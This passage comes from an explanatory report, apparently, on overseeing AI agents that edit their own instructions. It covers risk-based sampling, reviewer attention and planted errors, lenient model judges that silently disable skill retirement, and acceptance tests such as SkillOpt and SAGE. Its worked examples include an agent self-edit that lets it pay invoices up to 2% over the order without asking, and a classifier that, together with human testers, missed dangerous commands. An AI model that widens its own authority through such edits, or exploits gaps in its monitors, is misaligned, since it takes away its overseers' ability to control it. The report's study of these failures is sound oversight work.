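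Risk scores also become less accurate over time. Abreu and colleagues caution that their models may degrade and need retraining as software development changes. Self-edits could change faster, because a new model may make different mistakes from the first day. Continued sampling of the lower tier would eventually reveal the change, but the fifteen weeks of clean edits would be little evidence about the new model. After a model change, the company should restart the count and read a larger sample for a while. Meta's system uses a shorter period for its coding agent, requiring each stored prompt to have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days.

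### Edits that nobody reads

In the weekly example, 150 of the 200 edits remain unread. If the software applies them anyway, about 2.5 bad edits go live each week, including those the reviewer reads but misses. That is about ten every four weeks, compared with the limit of one a month in the earlier calculation. If the software holds the unread edits instead, about three bad edits go live each month, but the company loses nearly 150 good ones every week. A company that samples edits still has to choose between these options, and if its software applies unread edits after a few days, it has chosen the first, perhaps without anyone noticing.

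RADAR is the strongest evidence for letting low-risk changes through. When Adams and colleagues reported on it, it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and about 332,000 of them had gone into the code. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often.

However, RADAR selects safe changes, so they should have fewer problems whoever reviews them. In the earlier figures from Abreu and colleagues, the safer half of Meta's changes caused severe faults at roughly a fifth to an eighth of the rate of the riskier half, before any effect from RADAR's other filters. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. Their results show that Meta can identify many changes that rarely cause trouble, but not that human review of them would have been useless.

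Most of RADAR's changes have to pass automatic checks and a review by a language model, and AI-written changes then wait for a set time during which a person can still reject them. A company that only scored its agents' self-edits would have much less protection. It would also take longer to notice a mistake, because a bad instruction rarely causes an outage.

A company can handle unread edits according to how easy they are to reverse. It could apply unread formatting edits after a delay and keep the old version. An edit that affects several people could first take effect only for the person whose correction prompted it. Top-tier proposals should wait for a reviewer even when the queue is full, and expire if nobody reviews them.

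The log should also record which edits went live unread, which OpenClaw's log doesn't do. If a payment goes wrong six months later, an investigator should be able to see that the rule behind it had a low risk score and no reviewer, and then check the other edits that went live for the same reason.

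## Experiments on keeping reviewers attentive

Choosing the right self-edits to read helps only if the reviewer reads them attentively. Experiments support two ways to keep her attentive. She can form her own view before seeing the machine's answer, or the company can plant known errors among the real items. Both methods have raised detection, but they take time and don't prevent all mistakes. The experiments used meals, letters and X-ray images, so nobody knows how much either method would help with self-edits.

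### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. The paper is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. The idea goes back to Bainbridge, who discussed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. An operator who no longer runs the process by hand loses skill and loses track of what the process is doing, but still has to step in when something goes wrong.

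Something similar could happen in Maria's department. If the agent matches invoices to orders for two years, the accountants will handle few mismatches themselves, and new employees may never have handled one. They would then find it harder to judge whether 2% is a sensible limit.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how agents could speed up this decline. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate models. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed explanations, training on those approvals could lead models to write more such explanations. An agent that edits its own instructions might make the same change without retraining, by saving a note that the user prefers short reasons.

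Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent follows a plan with many steps and takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that users already report difficulty staying attentive, and that agents may be changing too quickly for people to adapt.

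The comparison with search engines fits self-edits better than live supervision, because a draft waits in the queue until someone reads it. Reviewers may also adapt within a session, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved more silent defects in the second half than in the first. Much of the evidence for a lasting decline concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays. To find out whether reviewing has the same effect, researchers would have to track the same reviewers' detection rates for months.

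Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. An amendment makes the requirement apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Thinking before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing changes how people make a decision so that they have to think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 online participants. Each question showed a picture of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement of similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the pictures it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

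Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Under the forcing designs, participants either made their own choice first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Others had no AI. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
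| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. But people still followed the wrong suggestion almost half the time, and people without AI did much better on the same questions. Forcing made no detectable difference to overall accuracy. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that accuracy fell slightly when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%, but the difference could be due to chance.

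Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ones that showed the suggestion immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is stronger evidence of a conflict between preference and performance. A company that lets reviewers choose the review page they like best might therefore get the one on which they catch the fewest bad edits.

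Forcing also helped participants more if they enjoyed demanding thinking. Among those who did, the share who got both choices right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

For self-edits, the review page could hide the agent's reason until the reviewer has written one sentence about what the edit will do. For the invoice rule, she might write, "The agent will pay bills up to 2% over the order without asking." When she then reads that the change avoids unnecessary questions about currency differences, she can see that it covers much more than currency differences.

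This differs slightly from what Buçinca and colleagues tested, because the edit is the agent's suggestion and the reviewer has already seen it. A closer equivalent would first show the reviewer only the old rule and Maria's conversation, and ask her what change she would make. She would probably write something about exchange rates on foreign bills, so the 2% limit would stand out when she saw the agent's version.

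A timer that disables the Approve button for 30 seconds is probably less useful. In the meal experiment, the delay came before the suggestion, when participants could still form their own idea. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that making people spend longer on a difficult search did not reduce the number of rare targets they missed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that excessive disruption can overload people and worsen their performance.

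### Planting known errors

People miss targets more often when targets are rare, and planting extra ones can make them seem more common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the best-known test, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search 1,000 luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and told participants whether their answers in the bursts were right. The miss rate in the ordinary images was then no higher than in the bursts.

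A burst of frequent targets can restore detection, but in the original test it also made people raise more false alarms without improving their ability to tell targets from other objects. Bursts did improve that ability in two later studies, of cervical cancer screening and airport screening. The effect wears off within a few dozen images, and the original test needed 400 extra images for every 1,000 ordinary ones.

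Planted targets can help whether they come in bursts or are scattered through the task. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, a tenth of which contained a T. They added 50 extra screens, either in one block or scattered among the others. Both arrangements improved detection by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with 81 students, scattered targets raised detection from 68.7% to 74.4%. They helped even when students got no feedback on them, though students who did get feedback were more accurate overall.

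The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os, planting only Ts did not make them better at finding Os, and vice versa. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets led people to look first at similar shapes, but not to inspect more of the screen.

A company that plants only self-edits that widen the agent's permissions might therefore make its reviewers better at noticing those, but not at noticing edits that delete an instruction to ask. It would need to plant examples of each kind of harm it cares about. But people might learn a broader category, such as edits that let the agent do something it used to ask about. Becker and colleagues raise a similar possibility for weapons, but say it needs testing.

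Airports in many countries already use planted targets. Software adds an image of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener the image was fake after she spots it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted the system, compared with those that hadn't. Screeners also found the work more engaging. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and the system's performance data are classified.

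*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether planted targets worked better than a second reader. In two small laboratory experiments, either two people viewed each image or one person viewed it along with many planted targets, so that everyone saw the same number of images. Planted targets made people more willing to report a target but did not clearly make them better at telling real targets from false ones. In the first experiment, people shown planted targets also took longer to decide that an image contained no target, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5. A second reader is therefore a reasonable alternative, though, according to the paper, two people often miss the same targets.

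A planted self-edit might be described as tidying up the *supplier-invoices* skill but remove the instruction to ask about mismatches. The software would have to stop the edit from going live even if the reviewer approved it, and then show her the fault. Reviewers should know in advance that the queue contains planted errors. The company could adapt the planted errors from bad edits it has already found, because reviewers may learn to recognise invented ones by their style.

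Feedback on every decision makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, but feedback on planted errors should have a different effect. Caruso and colleagues explain that people who get feedback only during bursts use them to estimate how common targets are.

### Checklists, breaks and changes of task

The best controlled evidence on breaks is still the early work on attention, such as Jenkins's experiment, in which short interruptions helped. His participants paused for 30 seconds every five minutes, which would take up about 9% of a reviewer's time. That is probably worthwhile for someone who reviews 50 drafts in one sitting, but not for someone who reviews two a day.

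Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI, but don't test any of these. Rotation might help the accountants keep their accounting skills and learn what the agent does. It could also make reviews slower, because each new reviewer has to learn the agent's skills and who uses them.

The evidence on checklists comes mainly from medicine. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which measures applied at the moment of diagnosis, such as checklists, improved accuracy more than training beforehand. A reminder may not be enough, since adding the word "Verify" to the computer's instructions made no difference in Skitka's experiment. A reviewer can also tick "I have checked the session" without opening it.

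A checklist for self-edits could instead require the reviewer to copy the sentence from the session that supports each new rule. For the invoice proposal, the reviewer could copy Maria's remark about the exchange rate but would find nothing to support the 2% limit.

Another approach is to change the question reviewers answer. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants always picked the item most similar to a target. They missed far fewer rare targets, but had to pick something even when no target was present. According to Becker and colleagues, the extra misses returned when other researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target. A reviewer could mark the most worrying sentence in each edit, but might still be reluctant to judge it bad enough to reject the edit.

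### What an extra two minutes costs

If cognitive forcing adds two minutes to a six-minute review, a reviewer can complete 7.5 reviews an hour instead of 10. The reviewer has to become much more accurate to make up for this.

In the meal experiment, forcing reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions by roughly a quarter. Suppose the reviewer normally catches two thirds of the bad proposals she reads, and forcing reduces her misses by the same proportion. Her detection rate rises from 67% to 75%. But if forty proposals arrive each day and unread ones go live, she will catch 14% of all the bad ones instead of 17%, because she reads fewer proposals. She would need a detection rate of 89% to catch as many as before.

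If unread proposals wait instead, forcing looks better. A quarter fewer of the bad proposals she reads get through, although the queue grows faster.

Using the remedy only on risky proposals takes less of reviewers' time. In the earlier example of risk-based sampling, six of the ten daily reviews were in the top tier. Adding two minutes to each of those six leaves time for two other reviews instead of four, so the total falls from ten to eight.

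Reviewing planted errors also takes time. Becker and colleagues planted one for every five real items. At that rate, a reviewer with time for ten proposals could decide about eight real ones. If a company also used forcing on every proposal and a short pause every five minutes, she could decide fewer than six.

### Measuring how well people review

Planted errors give the most direct measure of a reviewer's detection rate, but a reliable estimate takes a long time to collect. With one planted error for every 20 real proposals, a reviewer who decides on ten proposals a day sees about ten planted errors a month. If she catches seven of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The company should combine several months of results or pool results across the team. It should also check a sample of rejected proposals, because a reviewer who rejects everything will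 catch every planted error.

Reading time is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for review times that don't increase with complexity. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a date format and six minutes on a payment rule is probably adjusting well to the task, while one who spends 90 seconds on each probably isn't, even if her average is reasonable. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers look for more evidence when the stakes rise. For self-edits, looking for more evidence would mean opening the session and the other files before approving a payment rule.

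Later reversals of approved edits show how those edits turned out, but like reverts of code, they include only the faults that someone noticed. Some reversals also have causes other than poor review, as when a supplier changes currency and a good rule no longer applies. The company should record the reason for each reversal and have someone re-examine a random sample of approved edits that nobody has reversed.

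### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

Each of these measures can be gamed. If managers judge a reviewer by her reading time, she can leave the page open without reading it. If they judge her by how many planted errors she catches, she can reject anything unusual or compare notes with colleagues about which errors the company is currently planting. Counting reversals against whoever approved the edit could make people reluctant to undo a bad rule.

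Monitoring may also do little to help reviewers catch the rarest errors. Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which filming people improved their overall detection but did not reduce the extra misses that occurred when targets were rare.

In the United States, an airport screener whose monthly score on planted images falls below the standard must attend remedial training. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors could be given a break or a different task, as well as retraining. They would also remove targets for output volume and bar people from approving work they benefit from, which would rule out Maria as the approver of the invoice rule.

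A company could show reviewers their own results on planted errors and give managers only the team's figures. If the whole team misses more planted errors in weeks with long queues, the likely cause is workload, which retraining would not fix.

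## AI reviewers and automatic acceptance tests

A company with more self-edits than its staff can read may hand some of the review to software. A model can summarise an edit for the human reviewer or judge it in the reviewer's place. Software can also run an acceptance test, in which the edited agent works through a set of tasks and the edit stays only if the results meet a set rule. Of the three, tests best show whether an edit improves the agent's work, but they can't show whether anyone wanted the change or had the authority to make it.

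### Summaries that leave out what matters

A model might summarise the 2% invoice rule as "Reduces unnecessary questions about small price differences on supplier invoices." The summary contains nothing false, but it omits that the agent will now schedule payments it used to ask about, that the rule covers domestic suppliers, and that Maria never mentioned 2%. It also gives the reviewer no reason to open the full text, as a clumsier summary might. In their survey, Newman and colleagues found a similar pattern in code review, where descriptions had improved but authors were less able to explain their changes.

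The model would be more useful if it answered specific questions and the human reviewer could check the answers. It could quote every deleted sentence, list what the agent may now do without asking, and copy the session line that supports each new rule. For the "2%" figure, it would have to report that it found no such line.

A summary could also state what kind of evidence supports the edit. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that splits an agent's past work into subtasks and labels each one by how its success can be judged. The environment may confirm the result, as when a program passes its tests, success may depend on a person's preference, or there may be no clear signal. For the invoice rule, the summary would show that the evidence was one person's complaint. SkillsVote uses these labels to control its own edits, so whether they would help a human reviewer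 is an open question.

### Models that judge edits

*EvoSpatial* (2026) reports that the judgments of a model managing an agent's library of skills matched people's 84% of the time. The model accepted 9% of the cases that the evidence didn't support, and it gave the same verdict 90% of the time when asked again. Agreement with people is a limited standard because people miss many faults themselves.

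Performance on tasks is a better standard. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), a model judge scored finished skills from their text alone. The skill with the higher score also did better in tests in 108 of 126 pairs (85.7%), though the pairs aren't independent because the same skills appeared in several of them. So reading a skill reveals something about how well it will work. But finished skills can differ in many ways, and a one-sentence edit gives a judge much less to go on.

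*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) concludes that when a model judges an answer without a correct one to compare it with, its ability to evaluate the answer is limited by its ability to solve the task. A model that doesn't know a company's purchasing policy couldn't decide the Swiss invoice correctly, so it probably couldn't judge a rule about such invoices either. Giving the judge the policy would help. A larger model without the policy might still judge the rule wrongly and only write a better explanation.

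### When a judge passes failures

A judge's errors do the most damage when they are all in the same direction. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that creates skills from its failures and retires skills that don't help. The agent wrote sections of research reports, and its skills were writing habits, such as ways to cite sources. A program checked each section for five kinds of fault, including numbers without a source, and passed it only if it found none. The researchers treated the program's verdicts as correct, then falsified some before the agent learned from them.

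The agent retired a skill after at least 24 uses if no more than 45% of the sections written with it had passed. If the judge passes a share g of the failed sections and never fails a good one, then

observed pass rate = true pass rate + g × (1 − true pass rate).

If a skill's true pass rate is 40%, the agent should retire it. But if the judge passes every success and 20% of failures, the observed pass rate is 52% and the agent keeps the skill. If the judge also rejects 20% of successes, the observed rate is 44% and the agent still retires it. When the judge passes more than 45% of failures, even a skill that fails every time looks good enough to keep, and collecting more data doesn't help.

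In the experiments, the agent retired about seven skills per run on a difficult set of sections when the verdicts were correct, and about as many when the errors were random. It retired none once the false-pass rate reached 45%. On programming tasks, it retired an average of 0.3 skills per run when the false-pass rate was 70%.

The study shows clearly that a lenient judge can stop the agent from retiring skills, but the agent's overall results often gave no sign of this. With 70% false passes, performance held steady on two sets of tasks where failures were common and fell by 3.6 percentage points on a third where they were scarcer. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the failure silent. The study does not establish that the unretired skills made the agent much worse. A closer comparison found no detectable difference in report quality between skills learned from true verdicts and skills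 learned with 45% false passes. Even with true verdicts, the skills produced no detectable overall improvement.

The researchers introduced the leniency themselves. The real model judge they examined was extremely strict, passing only about 1% of bad sections but also failing about 95% of good ones. A company that measured only how many faults such a judge let through would think the judge was excellent.

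The researchers propose auditing the judge before relying on it. They inserted one known fault at a time into 155 clean sections and counted how often each checker detected it. The checking program caught every example of the five kinds of fault it was built to find, but none of the claims the researchers had reversed and only 5% of the numbers they had altered. A separate model judge flagged 92.7% of the reversed claims and 98.5% of the altered numbers. If the audit puts the false-pass rate above the limit, the company should improve the judge or postpone self-editing. It should also audit good items to detect a judge that rejects nearly everything.

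### How an acceptance test works

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that later work on acceptance tests usually starts from. The agent works through a batch of tasks with its current skill, and a second model reads the record and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. By default, the method makes at most four edits at a time, and later at most two.

SkillOpt divides its tasks into three groups. The training tasks supply the experience from which the second model writes edits, and the selection tasks decide whether an edit stays. The test tasks play no part until the end, when they show how well the finished skill works. If J(S) is the average score of skill S on the selection tasks, SkillOpt keeps the edited skill S′ only if

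J(S′) > J(S).

It rejects ties and keeps a temporary list of rejected edits so that the second model can avoid proposing them again. Removing that list lowered the final score on a spreadsheet benchmark from 77.5% to 72.9%.

With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt raised the average score on the final test tasks of six benchmarks from 58.8% with no skill to 82.3%. Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files generally didn't help coding agents solve more tasks. The two studies used different tasks, but the contrast suggests that testing edits is worthwhile. Some of SkillOpt's largest gains came on spreadsheets and document questions, where procedure and answer format matter a lot.

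The finished skills each contained only one to four accepted edits. A person could read that many carefully, even if the software had tried and rejected dozens of others, so running an acceptance test before human review could shorten the queue.

The benchmarks came with correct answers, but Maria's department would have to build its own set, perhaps from old invoices that an experienced accountant had marked with the right action. It would need enough invoices to keep the ones used for writing edits separate from the ones used for testing them, because an edit written to fix one invoice will do well on that invoice.

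### A useless edit that passes by luck

An agent doesn't always get the same result on the same task. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 20 selection tasks and solved 12 with its current skill. After an edit that makes no difference, it still has a 42% chance of solving 13 or more, in which case SkillOpt's rule would accept the edit.

If the software tries ten such edits against the same score of 12, the chance that at least one beats it is

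1 − 0.58¹⁰ = 99.5%.

There is also about a 74% chance that at least one of the ten scores 15 or more. The company would then see the score rise from 60% to 75%, though the agent had not improved. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's quality, which decision researchers call the optimizer's curse.

Accepting an edit with a lucky score makes the next edit harder to accept, because it has to beat that score. This limits the number of useless edits accepted, but it can also exclude a useful edit that scores slightly lower. Using the same tasks each time prevents an edit from getting an easier set by luck, but the agent's answers can still vary. In October, *SkillSpec* (2026) still used the strict-improvement rule in one of its two phases, comparing a single run on a fixed set of tasks with a stored score. Its other phase used repeated paired comparisons.

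A separate set of test tasks gives the finished skill a fair score, as it did for SkillOpt. But if the company tries more edits whenever the score is too low, the test tasks become selection tasks.

### The statistical conditions in SAGE

An average score can also rise while the agent gets worse at some tasks. SkillsVote reports that, with GPT-5.2, its updates raised the overall score on a programming benchmark from 51.1% to 53.7% but lowered the score on the hardest tasks from 40.7% to 34.0%.

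Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a rule that deals with both problems. It runs the current and edited skills on the same tasks and compares their results task by task. Each result must be either a success or a failure.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | Wins: tasks that only the edited skill solves |
| ℓ | Regressions: tasks that only the current skill solves |
| n | Tasks that the current skill solves |
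| λ | The number of wins that balance one regression, at least 1 (unrelated to the arrival rate λ used earlier) |
| Δ = w − λℓ | Net gain after the penalty for regressions |
| ρ = ℓ/n | Share of already solved tasks that the edit breaks (0 if n is 0) |
| m = w + ℓ | Tasks on which the two skills get different results |
| q = λ/(1 + λ) | Share of wins among those m tasks at which the edit breaks even |
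| p = Pr[Bin(m, q) ≥ w] | Chance of at least w wins in m tasks if each is a win with probability q |
| α | The limit that p must stay below |
| τ | The largest share of solved tasks that an edit may break |

SAGE keeps an edit only if

Δ > 0, p < α and ρ ≤ τ.

An edit's wins must outweigh its regressions, its gains must be unlikely to be due to luck, and it must not break too much that already worked. Setting λ, α and τ all to 1 gives SkillOpt's rule.

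SkillOpt would accept every edit in the next table because each has more wins than regressions. The last two columns show whether that difference is statistically significant at an illustrative α of 0.05.

| Wins | Regressions | λ | p | Below 0.05? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.36 | No |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.18 | No |

Wang and colleagues used SkillOpt's method to propose edits and compared the two acceptance rules on five benchmarks with four models. They measured the regression rate, which is the share of already solved tasks that accepted edits broke. SAGE lowered this rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and model and tied in the other. With DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 36.5% to zero on mathematics questions and from 42.8% to zero on document questions.

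A rule that accepted nothing would have no regressions either, so the final scores matter more. SAGE had the higher score in all 20 combinations, by an average of 8.73 points. On the mathematics questions with DeepSeek-V4, the score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. Comparing results task by task accounted for 6.20 of the 8.73 points, and the statistical test added the other 2.53. But the table of final scores has no row for the starting skill, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from picking good edits and how much from leaving the skill alone.

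Wang and colleagues conclude that SAGE helps most where the simpler rule causes the most regressions. This holds for the mathematics and document questions, but less well for the other tasks. With three of the four models, SAGE gained less on spreadsheets than on a simulated household benchmark, although the simpler rule caused more regressions on spreadsheets.

SAGE can also reject small but real improvements. At an α of 0.05 and a λ of 1, an edit with no regressions needs at least five wins to be accepted. An edit that fixes one rare kind of invoice may never get five unless someone collects more invoices of that kind.

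Repeated tries still make it more likely that a useless edit will pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their error limit applies to one comparison and that SAGE reuses the same tasks for many. With an α of 0.05, a useless edit has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one passes is at most 40% after ten useless edits and 87% after forty. The company could divide α by the number of edits it plans to try, but with ten tries, an edit without regressions would then need eight wins to pass. Alternatively, it could use new tasks from time to time.

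### Saving edits without a test

Some self-editing methods don't measure performance before they save a change. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) compared five methods for evolving skills on simulated trading tasks. SkillOpt and SkillBoost tested each edit before saving it. SkillX, Trace2Skill and SkillGrad saved edits after checks such as whether the new text was valid, non-empty and different from the old.

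The methods that tested their edits didn't always do better than the one that didn't. On tasks similar to those it had learned from, SkillOpt scored 0.763 points higher than an agent that never updated, but it scored 0.273 points lower than that agent when the conditions changed. Trace2Skill, which ran no test, improved on that agent in both cases (by 0.822 and 0.293 points). SkillBoost did best (1.597 and 0.537), although Lin and colleagues also developed it. Testing on familiar tasks apparently doesn't prevent an agent from learning something too specific to those tasks.

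In a separate comparison, the researchers ran one general method with and without its acceptance safeguards, then tried the edits on new tasks. The safeguards halved the rate of harmful acceptances, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. With or without the safeguards, the selection test agreed with performance on the new tasks only about 56% of the time. The safeguards made the agent more stable mainly by accepting fewer edits. Trading results are noisy, so tasks with clear right answers may give a more reliable test.

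*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a test that looks for cases where a new rule should fail. It sets separate limits for the gain, for failures in such cases, and for regressions on older cases. In one example, an agent had learned to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This rule was too broad, and narrowing it once removed the failures and kept 73.1% of the gain. A similar test for the invoice rule might use a domestic bill that is 1.9% too high. The rule would fail as long as someone had marked "ask first" as the right answer.

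### Whether a person and a classifier add up

Anthropic ran its classifier on the same planted commands that its paid testers saw in permission prompts, and it reports enough counts to check whether the testers caught what the classifier missed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

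The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all dangerous commands. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

Multiplying the two miss rates therefore makes the combination look safer than it was. The calculation 86.4% × 11.0% gives a joint miss rate of 9.5%, or about 100 commands, but 110 got past both. Stopping every command that either of them objected to would have raised the total from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The correct formula is

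joint miss rate = classifier's miss rate × person's miss rate on what the classifier missed.

The second factor was 95% here, most likely because some commands were harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. In practice, the person might do even worse, because she would know that the classifier had already allowed the command.

The overlap could be smaller for self-edits because the two reviewers may have different information. An accountant knows how her company buys supplies, while a model can read every session and instruction file in seconds. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, the program and the model judge complemented each other because the program checked form and the model judge checked meaning. But the overlap could be larger if both reviewers relied on the agent's explanation. In the case of the invoice rule, the accountant and the model would then both miss the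 2% limit. A company can measure the overlap by giving both reviewers the same planted errors and counting the ones that neither catches.

### What tests cannot settle

Whether a change is wanted depends on people's preferences. Suppose the accounts department scores its agent by how many invoices it finishes without asking an unnecessary question. The 2% rule would probably raise that score. The department might still prefer that the agent ask a few extra questions rather than pay more than the agreed price, but the score won't reflect that preference unless someone builds it into the test.

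Maria's colleagues may like the rule, but they can't authorise it if the company allows only a manager to waive a check on payments. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) argues that if an agent does just as well without a piece of advice on how to do a task, the advice is probably redundant. But success can't justify deleting a rule about who may authorise an action if the tests never varied who was asking. An agent tested only on invoices that match their orders would score just as well without the instruction to stop and ask. The paper adds that a more capable model may need less advice but doesn't gain any more authority to act.

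Tests also reveal little about situations they don't include. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that selecting for performance can eliminate safety tools, and that a dangerous tool persists once it has proved useful. The argument is plausible, since a safety check often takes time on every task and helps on very few. Separate tests for harm can cover part of the gap, but only for harms that someone has thought of in advance. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes paired tests in which an agent without evolved skills must first be able to finish a task without causing a specified harm. If an agent with evolved skills then causes that harm, the skills are the likely reason.

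### Whether to replace routine human review

The practical argument for automation is the volume of work. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that refining skills by hand becomes more impractical as their number grows. In the earlier calculations, a reviewer with an hour a day could decide on at most fifteen of the forty proposals that arrived.

Some evidence also suggests that routine human approval achieves little. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and the software company that moved much of its code review to AI saw no rise in the share of changes it later reverted. Developers can also improve software and measure the result. After Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new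 version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

One reason to keep human reviewers is that this evidence is limited. Anthropic's test used clearly dangerous commands, and an accountant reading a payment rule knows things that a tester in a practice environment didn't. The counts also leave out harmless commands, so they don't show how often the classifier blocks those. People who read edits also learn what their agent will do, and a company that stops reading them may lose the knowledge it needs to write good tests. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems.

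Much of this disagreement comes from considering different kinds of edit. If a change to date formats is easy to undo, nobody needs to authorise it, and a test on fifty old invoices is probably better than a glance from a tired reviewer. But a person with the authority to decide should read any change that lets the agent spend money without asking, because a high test score doesn't show whether the agent should be allowed to do that.

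Automation would also change how the reviewer uses her time. Suppose she has an hour a day and six risky edits to read at six minutes each. If tests handle the routine edits, she has 24 minutes left to audit the model judge and turn recent mistakes into new test cases. A test case for overcharged invoices would check every later change to the skill, whereas a careful review protects the company from only one bad edit.
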